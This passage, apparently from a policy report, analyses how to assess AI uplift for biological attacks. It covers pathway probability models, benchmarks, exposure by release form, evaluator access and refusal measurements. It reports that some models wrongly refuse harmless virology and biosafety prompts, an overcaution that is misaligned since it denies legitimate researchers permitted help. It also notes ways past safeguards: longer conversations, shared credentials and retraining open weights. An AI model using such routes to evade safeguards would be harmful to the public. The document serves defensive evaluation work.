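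Some biologists are far more sceptical. According to a bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks, they believe that designing viruses is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best people can do, and that even states would struggle to assemble the expertise for production. The bioengineer names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy among those who dismiss the threat too readily. This is an opponent's summary, so the biologists' own views may be more qualified.

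These groups would act differently. The sceptics, as described, expect the barriers to hold. Peppin and colleagues say only that nobody has shown that AI lowers them. They want better experiments and a shift in attention from general chatbots to models built or trained for biology. Smith and colleagues would keep testing general models and hold off on testing the specialised tools, so a government with one testing budget could not follow both recommendations.

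### How the steps combine

If an attack has n steps and every one must succeed, its overall chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones have succeeded. Sometimes several routes serve the same step and any of them is enough. The step then fails only if every route fails, so with m independent routes its chance of success is

p = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₘ)

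where each r is the chance that one route works. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses both formulas for cyberattacks, where an intruder might get into a network either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw.

Take an invented pathway with two planning steps, each with a chance of 0.5, and three physical steps, each with a chance of 0.1.

| Change | Chances at the five steps | Overall chance | Multiple |
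|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.00025 | 1 |
| Planning becomes much easier | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.00081 | 3.2 |
| Planning always succeeds | 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.001 | 4 |
| One physical step has three independent routes at 0.1 instead of one | 0.5, 0.5, 0.27, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.00068 | 2.7 |
| Each physical step becomes twice as likely to succeed | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.002 | 8 |

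A model that raised both planning steps from 0.5 to 0.9 would show a large gain in a planning trial, but the overall chance would rise only from 2.5 to 8.1 in 10,000. Even perfect planning would bring it to only 10 in 10,000. Improving a step with chance p can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p, which is 10 for a step at 0.1 but about 1.1 for a step at 0.9. Models already do well at reading and planning, so further gains there can add little to the overall chance.

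That argument is strong as long as AI doesn't make the physical steps easier. If a model doubled the chance of success at each of the three physical steps, it would help the attacker twice as much as perfect planning would. Each improvement would look modest on its own, and a small trial of any one step could easily miss it.

A small overall chance may also be too large to accept. Righetti's baseline probability of an epidemic is only 0.15% a year, but expected deaths are still in the thousands a year because each epidemic would kill so many people.

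### When one skill serves several steps

Multiplying separate estimates for each step gives the wrong answer if success at every step depends on the same factor, such as the attacker's skill. Suppose one attacker in ten is a skilled laboratory worker who completes each physical step 90% of the time, and the others complete each one 1% of the time. The average success rate at each step is then about 10%, as in the invented pathway, and multiplying the averages gives a 0.1% chance of completing all three. The true figure is about 7.3%, or 73 times as high, because the attackers who complete one step are mostly the skilled ones, who are likely to complete the others too.

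The formula is still correct, because each p is meant to be the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. After one success, the chance of success at the next physical step rises from 10% to about 82%. But an expert estimating a single step may well give 10%. In its cyber calculation, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* ignores correlation between stages and does not vary the chance of success at each stage by type of attacker.

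Shared skill also changes what assessors should look for in a model. If troubleshooting separates the one in ten from the rest, a model that taught it well would raise the chance of success at all three physical steps, and would help much more than a model with complete information about only one step.

Repeated attempts matter for a similar reason. Ten independent tries at a step with a 10% chance of success will succeed at least once about 65% of the time. But if the attacker keeps failing because of a missing skill, the tenth try is no more likely to succeed than the first. Help with diagnosing failures could therefore help an attacker more than a better initial plan.

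In *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) respond to the claim that materials and equipment are the true bottleneck. They argue that this bottleneck may weaken as laboratory automation and outsourcing spread, that some kinds of knowledge help people past physical obstacles, and that knowledge of a more dangerous threat can raise the expected harm even if an attack is no more likely to succeed. These are good reasons to keep testing knowledge, but none of them shows how much a given score changes the chance of success at a physical step.

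### Skill that nobody has written down

Much of the disagreement about the physical steps is about tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes three kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, and AI assistants may do little to supply it. Weak tacit knowledge consists of adjustments to a procedure that people could explain but seldom write down. Communal tacit knowledge comes from combining several fields of expertise. An AI assistant that gives tailored instructions and draws on many disciplines could plausibly make up for a lack of weak or communal knowledge.

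OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge that covers all five stages of OpenAI's pathway. Its troubleshooting questions are meant to have answers that only people who have tried the procedure would know. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score for experts with PhDs, and below the 80% reached by expert consensus. But a written question can test only knowledge that can be put into words. High scores are therefore evidence about weak and perhaps communal tacit knowledge, and almost no evidence about whether a novice could physically do what the answer requires.

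According to Chan and colleagues' summary, Brent and McKelvey argue that people overstate tacit knowledge as a barrier, so laboratory trials with novices understate the risk. They also argue that frontier models can already guide a user accurately through a demanding virology procedure. If they are right, the probabilities for the physical steps in the invented pathway start well above 0.1, and a chatbot can raise them further.

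Biosecurity specialists such as Filippa Lentzos, whom Peppin and colleagues quote, hold nearly the opposite view to Brent and McKelvey, that people commonly overlook the importance of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey's evidence that models give accurate guidance is a reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is a barrier, but it doesn't yet show that novices can get past it. A user can have correct guidance and still fail because they don't notice that a culture looks wrong. The 153-participant trial, which measured what novices achieved, found no significant improvement in completing the tasks.

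A bioengineer in War on the Rocks argues that the laboratory work still requires a trained technician, but that tens of thousands of workers have the vocational skills to do it. Tacit knowledge can therefore be an obstacle for a novice but not for a group that recruits one of these workers.

### What design tools can now do

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of AI-enabled biological tools. In the report's summary figure, reprinted in a University of Virginia post of the same title (2025), the committee describes these tools as having limited ability to model and predict how a pathogen causes disease. A few months earlier, Peppin and colleagues had noted that even the best structure predictions worked less well for drug design than structures determined by experiment, and that the data for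 training biological tools were expensive and scattered.

Reliability has improved a great deal in some tasks. The bioengineer in War on the Rocks points out that about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a target worked in 2022, compared with about half in 2025. If each design counts as a separate route, the formula for alternative routes gives a laboratory that tests 20 designs a 2% chance of finding at least one that works at the old rate, while at the new rate it is almost certain to find one. This calculation treats the designs as independent, although designs from the same tool probably tend to fail together. Higher reliability reduces the number of experiments needed, and with it the size of the team, even if the best design is no better than before.

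Researchers have also gone from single proteins to whole viruses. They used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and according to Chan and colleagues 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. This is a real change from the tools that Peppin and colleagues reviewed. Its limits are just as important:

- Only about 5% of the designs were viable.
- Every design that survived was at least 92% identical to an existing virus.
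- The developers had removed viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, so the result is not direct evidence about those.
- Turning the designs into viruses took a lot of manual work.

Chan and colleagues separate such achievements into levels of increasing difficulty: predicting a structure, designing a working protein, designing a genome, building a viable organism, and building one with hazardous properties. Tools have clearly reached higher levels since 2024, but the National Academies saw the main limitation at the last level, which requires combining several traits in one organism. No example had been published as of September 2026, which suggests that this part of the finding still holds, although a malicious project would be unlikely to publish one.

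The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) makes the stronger claim that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance "across the pathogen engineering process". That could be true without contradicting the National Academies, because their finding concerned what specialised tools can predict, and a person given guidance must still carry out the work.

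Better design tools matter mainly to people who already have a laboratory. A novice attempting a known threat has no design step, so these tools don't change that person's overall chance of success. For an expert team attempting a novel threat, design may be the hardest step. War on the Rocks takes a middle position, arguing that AI tools let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in ways that used to require experts, but cannot invent viruses from scratch or replace the supply chain.

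### Agents and automated laboratories

Agents could make design tools useful to more people. The Frontier Model Forum lists tasks that users previously had to manage alone: choosing the right tool, working from a command line, preparing inputs, writing scripts, interpreting technical outputs and connecting several tools into one process. An agent can help with each of these without making any biological discovery. Lee and colleagues found that agents already have an early ability to work with design tools.

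Automation challenges the barriers-first view more directly because it concerns physical work. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no public experiments on the threat from AI-directed laboratories. Chan and colleagues now cite several demonstrations of AI doing or directing laboratory work, all in legitimate research. In one set of tests, an OpenAI model wrote programs that directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA correctly in three laboratory checks. In another project, AI agents with a two-armed robot grew and maintained cells about as well as people did by hand. An AI assistant for gene editing also helped junior researchers complete successful experiments.

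These systems worked in well-equipped laboratories with cooperative staff. War on the Rocks calls the present level of automation in cell culture "pitiful" and expects automated laboratories to become more common only in the 2030s. Even then, they will help only attackers who can get access to one. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of completing a physical step by hand, and an automated laboratory would always succeed. If the attacker has a 5% chance of getting access to such a laboratory, the overall chance of completing the step rises only to about 15%. With a 50% chance of access, it rises to 55%. Assessors should therefore track who can use automated laboratories and what checks their operators make, as well as what the robots can do.

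The combined evidence shows barriers falling fastest in design and software use, and more slowly in physical work. It gives the barriers-first view considerable support for novices today, but less for experts, who already have the manual skills and may get help from AI with the steps they used to find hardest.

### RAND's defences by actor and step

Assessors who start from barriers can also ask how to strengthen them. In August 2026, RAND (2026) published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, whose lead author is Steph Guerra. According to a Homeland Security News Wire article of the same title, her team assessed what different types of actor can do at each step from ideation to weaponisation, and how each defence would slow them down. They focused on the worst cases, which Guerra's interviewer on a RAND (2026) podcast described as events at least ten times the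 scale of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The report proposes nine mitigations. The last column below relates them to the three terms in expected harm: the number of attempts (N), the chance that one succeeds (P) and the harm if it does (h).

| Purpose | Mitigations | What they cover | Term mainly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | 3 | Includes safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems | P |
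| Screen products and customers | 1 | Materials that an attacker would need | P |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of model use; shared warning signs | P |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | N, and h for outbreak response |

Closing one route to a step hinders well-resourced groups less because they have alternatives. If a state has three independent ways to complete a step, and each works 90% of the time, its chance of success is 99.9%. Closing one route lowers that only to 99%, but it would stop an individual who had no other route. RAND accordingly expects restrictions on information and materials to work best against individuals with few resources, and deterrence to matter more against states.

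One unusual question to a chatbot or one odd purchase may look harmless, but several together can form a pattern. No single company sees enough of these signals, so RAND recommends shared infrastructure for combining them to detect misuse. It also warns that some safeguards will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

RAND's public statements vary in how strongly they claim that AI has already lowered the barriers. The press release quotes Guerra as saying that AI "is lowering" technical, operational and motivational barriers, whereas the report's overview says that it might. She told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway and says that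 the end-to-end risk is very hard to test. These statements are compatible if AI has so far weakened mostly the early barriers. The case for the nine mitigations does not depend on a measured increase in risk, because RAND argues that waiting until the danger is undeniable would leave too little time to build the defences.

### A benchmark for each step

Nemesys Insights, which later worked with Amazon on the planning trial, has tried to turn the pathway into a benchmark. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier question sets are not tied to the particular tasks an attacker must complete, ignore differences between attackers, and leave out non-biological steps such as avoiding discovery.

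Ten biosecurity experts helped the team divide bacterial threats into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. They chose tasks that should remain core requirements for at least five years, and labelled each as essential or merely helpful. Seven experts and eight people without technical expertise then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The team kept 1,361 after removing duplicates, unsuitable questions and ones easily answered without AI. The team restricts the full task list to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint.

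Ackerman and colleagues avoid the word "chain" because their experts described feedback loops and alternative pathways, which is a reason not to apply the multiplication formula too literally. They also show how a total score can mislead. In a test of 100 questions in ten groups of ten, an all-round model might answer four questions in every group, 40 in all, while a specialised model answers every question in five groups and none in the others, 50 in all. If the groups were steps on a pathway, the specialised model would be more useful to an attacker who could manage the other five steps unaided, but an attacker who needed help with every step might prefer the all-round model, despite its lower score.

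Averaging scores across the Nemesys questions would create the same problem. Acquisition and production account for 40% of the questions and weaponisation for 8%, so an average would give acquisition and production almost five times as much weight as weaponisation, although an attacker has to succeed at all of these steps. Reporting results for each task avoids this and shows where a developer should concentrate its safeguards.

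Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tested the finished set of 1,010 prompts on one open model, which they do not name. Fifteen experts rated 942 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and the likelihood that a user would accept the answer instead of looking elsewhere. Each expert read roughly 200 to 400 answers, so repeating the exercise for every new model release would take a lot of expert time.

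The pilot showed that the procedure is workable. Its main limitation is that experts rated written answers at every step, including the physical ones. The benchmark therefore assesses planning across the whole pathway in more detail than earlier question sets, but assessing whether people can carry out the physical steps requires testing them in a laboratory.

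## Who can reach the capability: safeguards, vetted users and open weights

If the model in the Nemesys pilot had refused every prompt, the experts judging its answers could not have told whether it lacked the knowledge or was only refusing to give it. An attacker with an ordinary account would get no help in either case. But an assessor needs to know which is true, because refusals sometimes fail, developers sometimes relax them, and anyone who holds a model's weights can remove them.

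Assessors therefore disagree about whether to judge a model by what it can do without safeguards or by what its users can obtain from it in practice. In its report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that developers' frameworks typically cover both in two stages, first the capability and then the measures meant to contain it.

### When one measure stands in for the other

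A model that can answer 60% of a set of hard virology questions but refuses nine in ten of them scores 6%, the same as a much weaker model that refuses nothing and can answer only 6%. An assessor who reads the score as a measure of ability will treat the two alike, although a thief would gain far more from stealing the first model's weights. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that testers who have only the commercial version face this problem, because its guardrails can hide the model's full ability. Limits on the number of requests may also leave too few answers for a reliable result.

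The opposite mistake is to read the 60% as a measure of danger to the public. The model then appears equally risky whether forty employees or anyone with a browser can use it. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards gets no credit for them, so it has less reason to build them, and legitimate researchers may lose access to an adequately protected model.

Both scores are correct, but they describe different systems. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, uses this distinction as the starting point for a working group on comparing biological evaluations (NTI, 2026). It defines each result as specific to the system tested, including its tools, settings and safeguards, and to the test procedure, including how much access the testers had. Assessors need the score without safeguards to know how bad a safeguard failure would be, and the score with safeguards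 to know how much help users can get in normal use.

### Forms of release

Exposure is smallest when a developer keeps a model for its own staff. The remaining danger comes from insiders, intruders and theft of the weights. Opening the model to vetted users adds the risk that people will pass the checks dishonestly or lend their accounts to others. A public service admits everybody, but the developer can still filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, which it can't do once it releases the weights.

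Access to a model can move along this range without any change to the model itself. SecureBio reports that Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with strong cyber abilities so that they could find and repair weaknesses before the wider release. SecureBio calls this a success, but an ad hoc one, because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. Staged release would probably achieve less in biology, where defenders often need new vaccines or better disease surveillance, which take longer to produce than a software patch.

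*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* turns the form of release into a number. The paper takes the expected harm that AI would add if the model were on a public service, and multiplies it by an exposure multiplier, s:

added harm under a given release = s × added harm under public access

Public access has a multiplier of 1 by definition. Restricted releases fall below 1, and open weights can exceed 1 because people can copy and modify the model as well as use it. These are the paper's values for the two ends of its scale of attackers.

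| Form of release | Least skilled attackers | State-level attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 |
| Vetted users | 0.001 | 0.090 |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Public service | 1 | 1 |
| Open weights | 2 | 2 |

The paper calls these values "uncited author priors", meaning the authors' assumptions. They apply only to cyberattacks, and the paper gives none for biology.

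The paper also breaks the multiplier into parts that an auditor could in principle measure:

s = A × C × T × D + L

Here A is attackers' access, C the capability they retain despite the safeguards, T how much they can use the model, D the chance that monitoring misses them, and L leakage. As an invented example, suppose a tenth of attackers pass the checks, keep half the capability and get half the normal volume of use, while monitoring misses 40% of them. The product is 0.01, and leakage of 0.005 brings the multiplier to 0.015. Even perfect vetting could not bring it below 0.005, so past a certain point the developer would do better to spend its money on securing the weights.

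The result of the paper's cyber calculation depends heavily on assumed values. In that calculation, restricting the model to vetted users cuts the added harm from about $68 billion a year to about $0.3 billion. To stay below the paper's reference level of $1 billion, exposure has to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The assumed multipliers bring it to about 0.5%, but according to the paper, nobody has shown that a real vetting programme achieves this.

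Borrowing the cyber values for biology would be a mistake. Vetting looks so effective in the cyber calculation because most of the harm comes from low-skill criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check. In Righetti's model of epidemics, people with biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk at baseline, and a programme for vetted researchers is designed to admit them. The multiplier for vetted access in biology is therefore probably a good deal higher than the cyber average. The row for filtered services is also questionable because it implies that filters hinder states more than amateurs, when skilled attackers would presumably be better at getting past them.

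### A release decision that reverses

The choice of measure can matter a lot, as an example with two hypothetical models shows. In the example, a government prohibits any model release that would add more than 150 expected deaths a year.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Added deaths a year on an unfiltered public service | 600 | 100 |
| Planned release | Filtered public service | Open weights |
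| Exposure multiplier | 0.05 | 2 |
| Added deaths a year under the planned release | 30 | 200 |

An assessor who ignores exposure blocks C and approves D. One who includes it approves C and blocks D.

The approval of C relies on its multiplier of 0.05. C can have a multiplier of at most 0.25, which is the limit divided by the harm under public access (150/600). The developer therefore has to show that its safeguards remove at least three-quarters of the exposure, which is easier to demonstrate than the exact figure of 95% and gives an auditor a specific threshold to test. D passes if its multiplier is below 1.5, so the decision about D depends on whether open weights double exposure or increase it by only a third. Nobody has measured this for biology.

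C's capability still matters after the approval because someone could steal the weights and publish them. If the chance of that is 5% each year, and the multiplier is 2 when it happens, expected deaths rise from 30 to about 89. Theft accounts for two-thirds of the new total, and no test of the filtered service would have revealed this risk.

### What testers must be given

Outside testers can make both measurements only if the developer gives them suitable versions of the model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, and match them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

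| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Working days | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, visible reasoning, a version that does not refuse, filters on or off | Topics excluded from training, list of safeguards | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Further training on the testers' own data, the probabilities behind each output, the filters' responses | Detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 | Large jumps in capability |
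| AL3 | The model's internal states and the filters themselves | Full internal reports, breakdown of training data | More than 20 | Releases that depend on the test result |

Even the lowest access level includes a version of the model that does not refuse and the ability to switch filters off, so a tester who receives only the public product falls short of the minimum for either question. The access given in practice often falls short too. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they knew of no company that had allowed more than 20 working days. They also report that no outside evaluator had tried full AL3 access on a closed model, but they regard AL2 as clearly feasible.

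Developers have reason to be cautious about giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or details of the filters, and a dishonest one could misuse the version that does not refuse. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting accounts to what each tester needs and logging what testers do. These precautions take staff time, which is scarce just before a release, but that alone seems a weak reason to leave the model's full capability untested.

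The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. To meet the standard, which it helped write, SecureBio asks for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training and another close to the planned product. It discloses which version it used for each test and whether its access was inadequate. This disclosure may be the most useful part, because a reader who doesn't know which version produced a score can't tell which of the two questions the score answers.

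### Measuring refusals

*BioTIER* scores a model's safeguards with 542 prompts that 15 specialists wrote by hand. The specialists think that models should refuse 249 of them for everyone except a small group of biosecurity testers, and answer another 149 only for vetted researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless and should always get an answer. SecureBio's team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. They counted a response as a refusal if a filter blocked it, or if at least two of three language models judged that it lacked the substance of what the prompt asked for.

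The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 prompts that they should not answer for the general public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate, and eight Claude models exceeded 90%. OpenAI's larger recent models and xAI's reasoning models mostly fell between about 65% and 80%. Among the open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate, at 47.1%. Nearly all the models did poorly on one topic, which the paper does not name. Most answered every prompt about it, a gap that an overall score would not have shown.

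The team repeated the test on four models in July 2026, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Refused in first test | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro went from last of the four to second within weeks without becoming a new model. None of its refusals in the first test came from a filter on the service, but nearly all of them did in July. A safeguard score in a system card can therefore go out of date while the model's name stays the same. A capability score for a fixed version stays accurate for longer, although better tools can improve the same model's results.

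Stricter refusals can also block harmless work. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 78.7%. The wrongful refusals clustered in topics such as virology and biosafety. The specialists deliberately included many harmless questions on these topics, so Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate here should not be read as its rate for ordinary biology questions.

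Wrongful refusals matter more when dangerous requests are rare. A service might receive a million biology questions a month, 100 of them dangerous. A strict filter stops 96 of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 questions. A looser filter stops 90 and wrongly blocks 0.1%, or about 1,000. The strict filter therefore stops six more dangerous requests but blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. That may be justified if one of the six could contribute to an epidemic, but may not be if all six answers are in a library.

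Developers can sometimes strengthen safeguards with little loss of help on harmless requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 points, while its score on the harmless prompts moved by no more than about two. A developer with weak safeguards can probably improve them a lot before researchers notice. The choices are harder when safeguards are already strong and the remaining errors are on questions where specialists might disagree.

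The benchmark measures a model's refusal policy, which is only loosely related to harm. An answer counts even if it is wrong or useless, so a low refusal rate can overstate how much real help people get. A high refusal rate can understate exposure, because the team tested only single messages in English, and a persistent user might get more over a longer conversation. *BioTIER* describes its result as an upper limit on access to information, which holds for a user who gives up after a refusal but not for a determined attacker.

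Several AI firms helped fund the benchmark's development. According to the paper, they had no role in the prompts, the methods or the analysis.

### A separate report for each deployment

The 149 prompts in the middle group show a problem with giving each model one safeguard score. A service for vetted researchers that worked perfectly would refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts and answer the 149, so its refusal rate on the combined set would be 63%, lower than the rate GPT-5.5 had on its first test.

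In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, Sudarshan and Righetti (2026) propose that developers report on each major deployment separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Developers would use shared benchmarks, break down the results by type of biological risk and include the rate of wrongful refusals. They would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs after a bypass, so the safeguard report would also cover capability.

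Under two of the seven recommendations, developers would specify how safeguards should strengthen as a model's uplift grows, even if it stays within the same capability threshold, and how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge. The last two would give vetted researchers fuller access, with extra oversight to compensate. *BioTIER* lists weaknesses in vetting: shared credentials, impersonation and the difficulty of checking users' intent as well as their identity.

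The GovAI report states that current tests mostly cover the model's own refusals and leave out access checks and monitoring after release. These tests therefore provide evidence about C in the exposure formula, but very little about A, D or L. The report sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine all of these protections and indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. Such levels would suit biology better than a single multiplier, because a check that stops a novice may not stop an employee of a respected laboratory.

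### Suspicious requests in real use

Developers that host their models can also draw evidence from users' requests. A 2026 Anthropic report disclosed five cases of suspicious biological requests. Such cases can show that the concern is not purely hypothetical and that monitoring catches at least some of what it is meant to catch. They can also show assessors what worrying use looks like, which helps them write realistic tests.

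The five reported cases can't show how common misuse is. There could have been five real attempts, all caught by monitoring, or a hundred, of which monitoring caught one in twenty. There could also have been none, if every user involved was a researcher, a student or somebody testing the filters. A developer that reports no cases may have fewer malicious users than Anthropic or worse monitoring. A suspicious request also falls far short of an attack, so the count is weak evidence of the number of attempts in the expected-harm formula.

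Such cases also don't establish uplift, because one can rarely tell from a conversation log what the person could have found elsewhere or whether the answer moved the work forward. Anthropic selected and described the cases itself, so outsiders would need the underlying records and the number of accounts monitored to calculate a rate from them.

### Open weights

Once people can download a model, its developer can no longer examine logs of their use or adjust filters. What the model can do without safeguards is then almost the same as what a capable user can obtain from it. A refusal rate like gpt-oss-120b's 47.1% mostly describes casual use. An assessor has to ask what the model could do after someone else had trained it further, so Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for testers of such models to be able to do that training themselves.

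One kind of safeguard stays with the weights. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls it capability limitation. The developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, or alters the weights, so that the model lacks that knowledge. The taxonomy does not identify which combination of safeguards works best, because researchers are still working out how to measure how well safeguards resist attack.

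The main argument against releasing the weights of a highly capable model is that the developer can't correct a mistake. Google could tighten Gemini's filters within weeks, but nobody can recall copies from thousands of private computers. The weights may also become more useful to an attacker as others build better tools around them, so an assessor has to predict the model's peak ability over several years. A permissive open model also weakens other developers' precautions. On its own, the least cautious of the 52 models in *BioTIER* answered 379 of the 398 prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones, and concludes that the best safeguards offer little practical security if highly capable, permissive models are freely available.

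Supporters of open release can use the same evidence. If a comparable model is already public, publishing another adds little exposure. Keeping it closed denies it to scientists whose questions hosted models refuse or who lack the institutional affiliation that vetting requires. Openness also helps safety research. The deep methods in AL3 have proved most useful on open models, whose internal states anyone can inspect. Downloaded weights also don't change between tests, so other researchers can repeat a result, which was not possible with three of the four hosted models that SecureBio's team retested.

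The first of these arguments is the strongest, but it depends on what is being compared. The four-month gap refers to general capability, and a model could match its predecessors overall while far exceeding them in biology. The argument also applies to each new release in turn, unless assessors use a fixed baseline. If each new open model adds 10% to what the last one made possible, the total more than doubles after eight releases. The research argument better supports giving deep access to outside evaluators than to everyone, since a developer can provide much of that access through its own servers.

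If a model is far from useful to an attacker even after modification, it hardly matters that releasing its weights can't be undone, and the benefits of openness should outweigh the risk. The dispute is about models near a capability threshold, where the developer is unsure how dangerous the model is and would lose the ability to respond to any real danger by releasing the weights. The developer could host such a model first and publish the weights later. The delay would hold back some legitimate work, but hosting would produce records of real use and give testers time to study the model before its weights are released, which an immediate release would not.

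## Whether test scores predict success in the laboratory

Hosting a model for longer before publishing its weights is worthwhile only if testing in that time reveals what people could do with it. Much of that testing consists of written questions, on which models now outscore many specialists. Developers treat such scores as grounds for precaution, while people who focus on the physical barriers doubt that correct answers enable anyone to complete an experiment. In February 2026, two groups of researchers published studies of novices that bear directly on this disagreement. Novices with models did several times better on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet, but the researchers detected no improvement in how many novices finished the work in a laboratory.

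### What the virology test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, has 322 questions in its full version. Virology experts wrote and reviewed them, and the developers left out explicitly hazardous material. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question comes with four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. The virologists who took the test for comparison had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

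About three dozen virologists took the parts of the test that matched their expertise and averaged 22%. In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models. GPT-6 Astra's September scores fall within the same range. Refusals explain little of this apparent plateau, since SecureBio's figure excludes them.

| Who took the test | Score |
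|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Virologists in their own fields, without AI | 22% |
| Novices with models from 2025 | 27.7% |
| Best model in the original results, 2025 | 43.8% |
| Latest models in May 2026 | 55–61% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 55.8–57.8% |

All-or-nothing marking makes these gaps look wider than the underlying differences in knowledge. Suppose every question had six statements and a test-taker judged each one independently. The virologists, who scored 22%, would have been right about 78% of the statements, and a model that scored 58% would have been right about 91%. The model would still be clearly ahead, but the scores of 58% and 22% don't show that the virologists were right about most statements too. On the same assumptions, the novices with only the internet would have been right about 61% of the statements, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

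Scores reported under the same test name can also come from different sets of questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 questions that do not need images, out of 279, and warns that its results do not represent the full test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses a text-only part with 101 questions. Leaving out the images removes a kind of problem that is important in a laboratory, where people often have to judge from appearance whether something has gone wrong.

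On that text-only part, the Code World Model, an open model built for programming, scored about the same as the human experts and no better than other open models. If a programming model can match virologists on written troubleshooting, matching them no longer identifies the models that most need attention.

The larger limitation is that the test supplies much of what a novice would lack. The expert who wrote the question has already noticed the problem, decided which details matter, described them in the right terms and listed the possible answers. A novice has to do this before the model's knowledge can help, and must then recognise good advice and carry it out.

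Newer benchmarks remove some of that help. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects up to the point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria based on the laboratory's decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The benchmark had only 20 tasks, each agent attempted each task once, and the laboratory's choice may not have been the only good one. Still, the effect of the hints suggests that a test whose questions point to the relevant evidence will overstate how well a model performs without such help.

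In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks that use raw laboratory data. OpenAI notes that existing benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use the knowledge in AI models. They gave 57 novices tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one coding or design task, either with or without models. Participants with access could use several leading models from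 the first half of 2025 and compare their answers.

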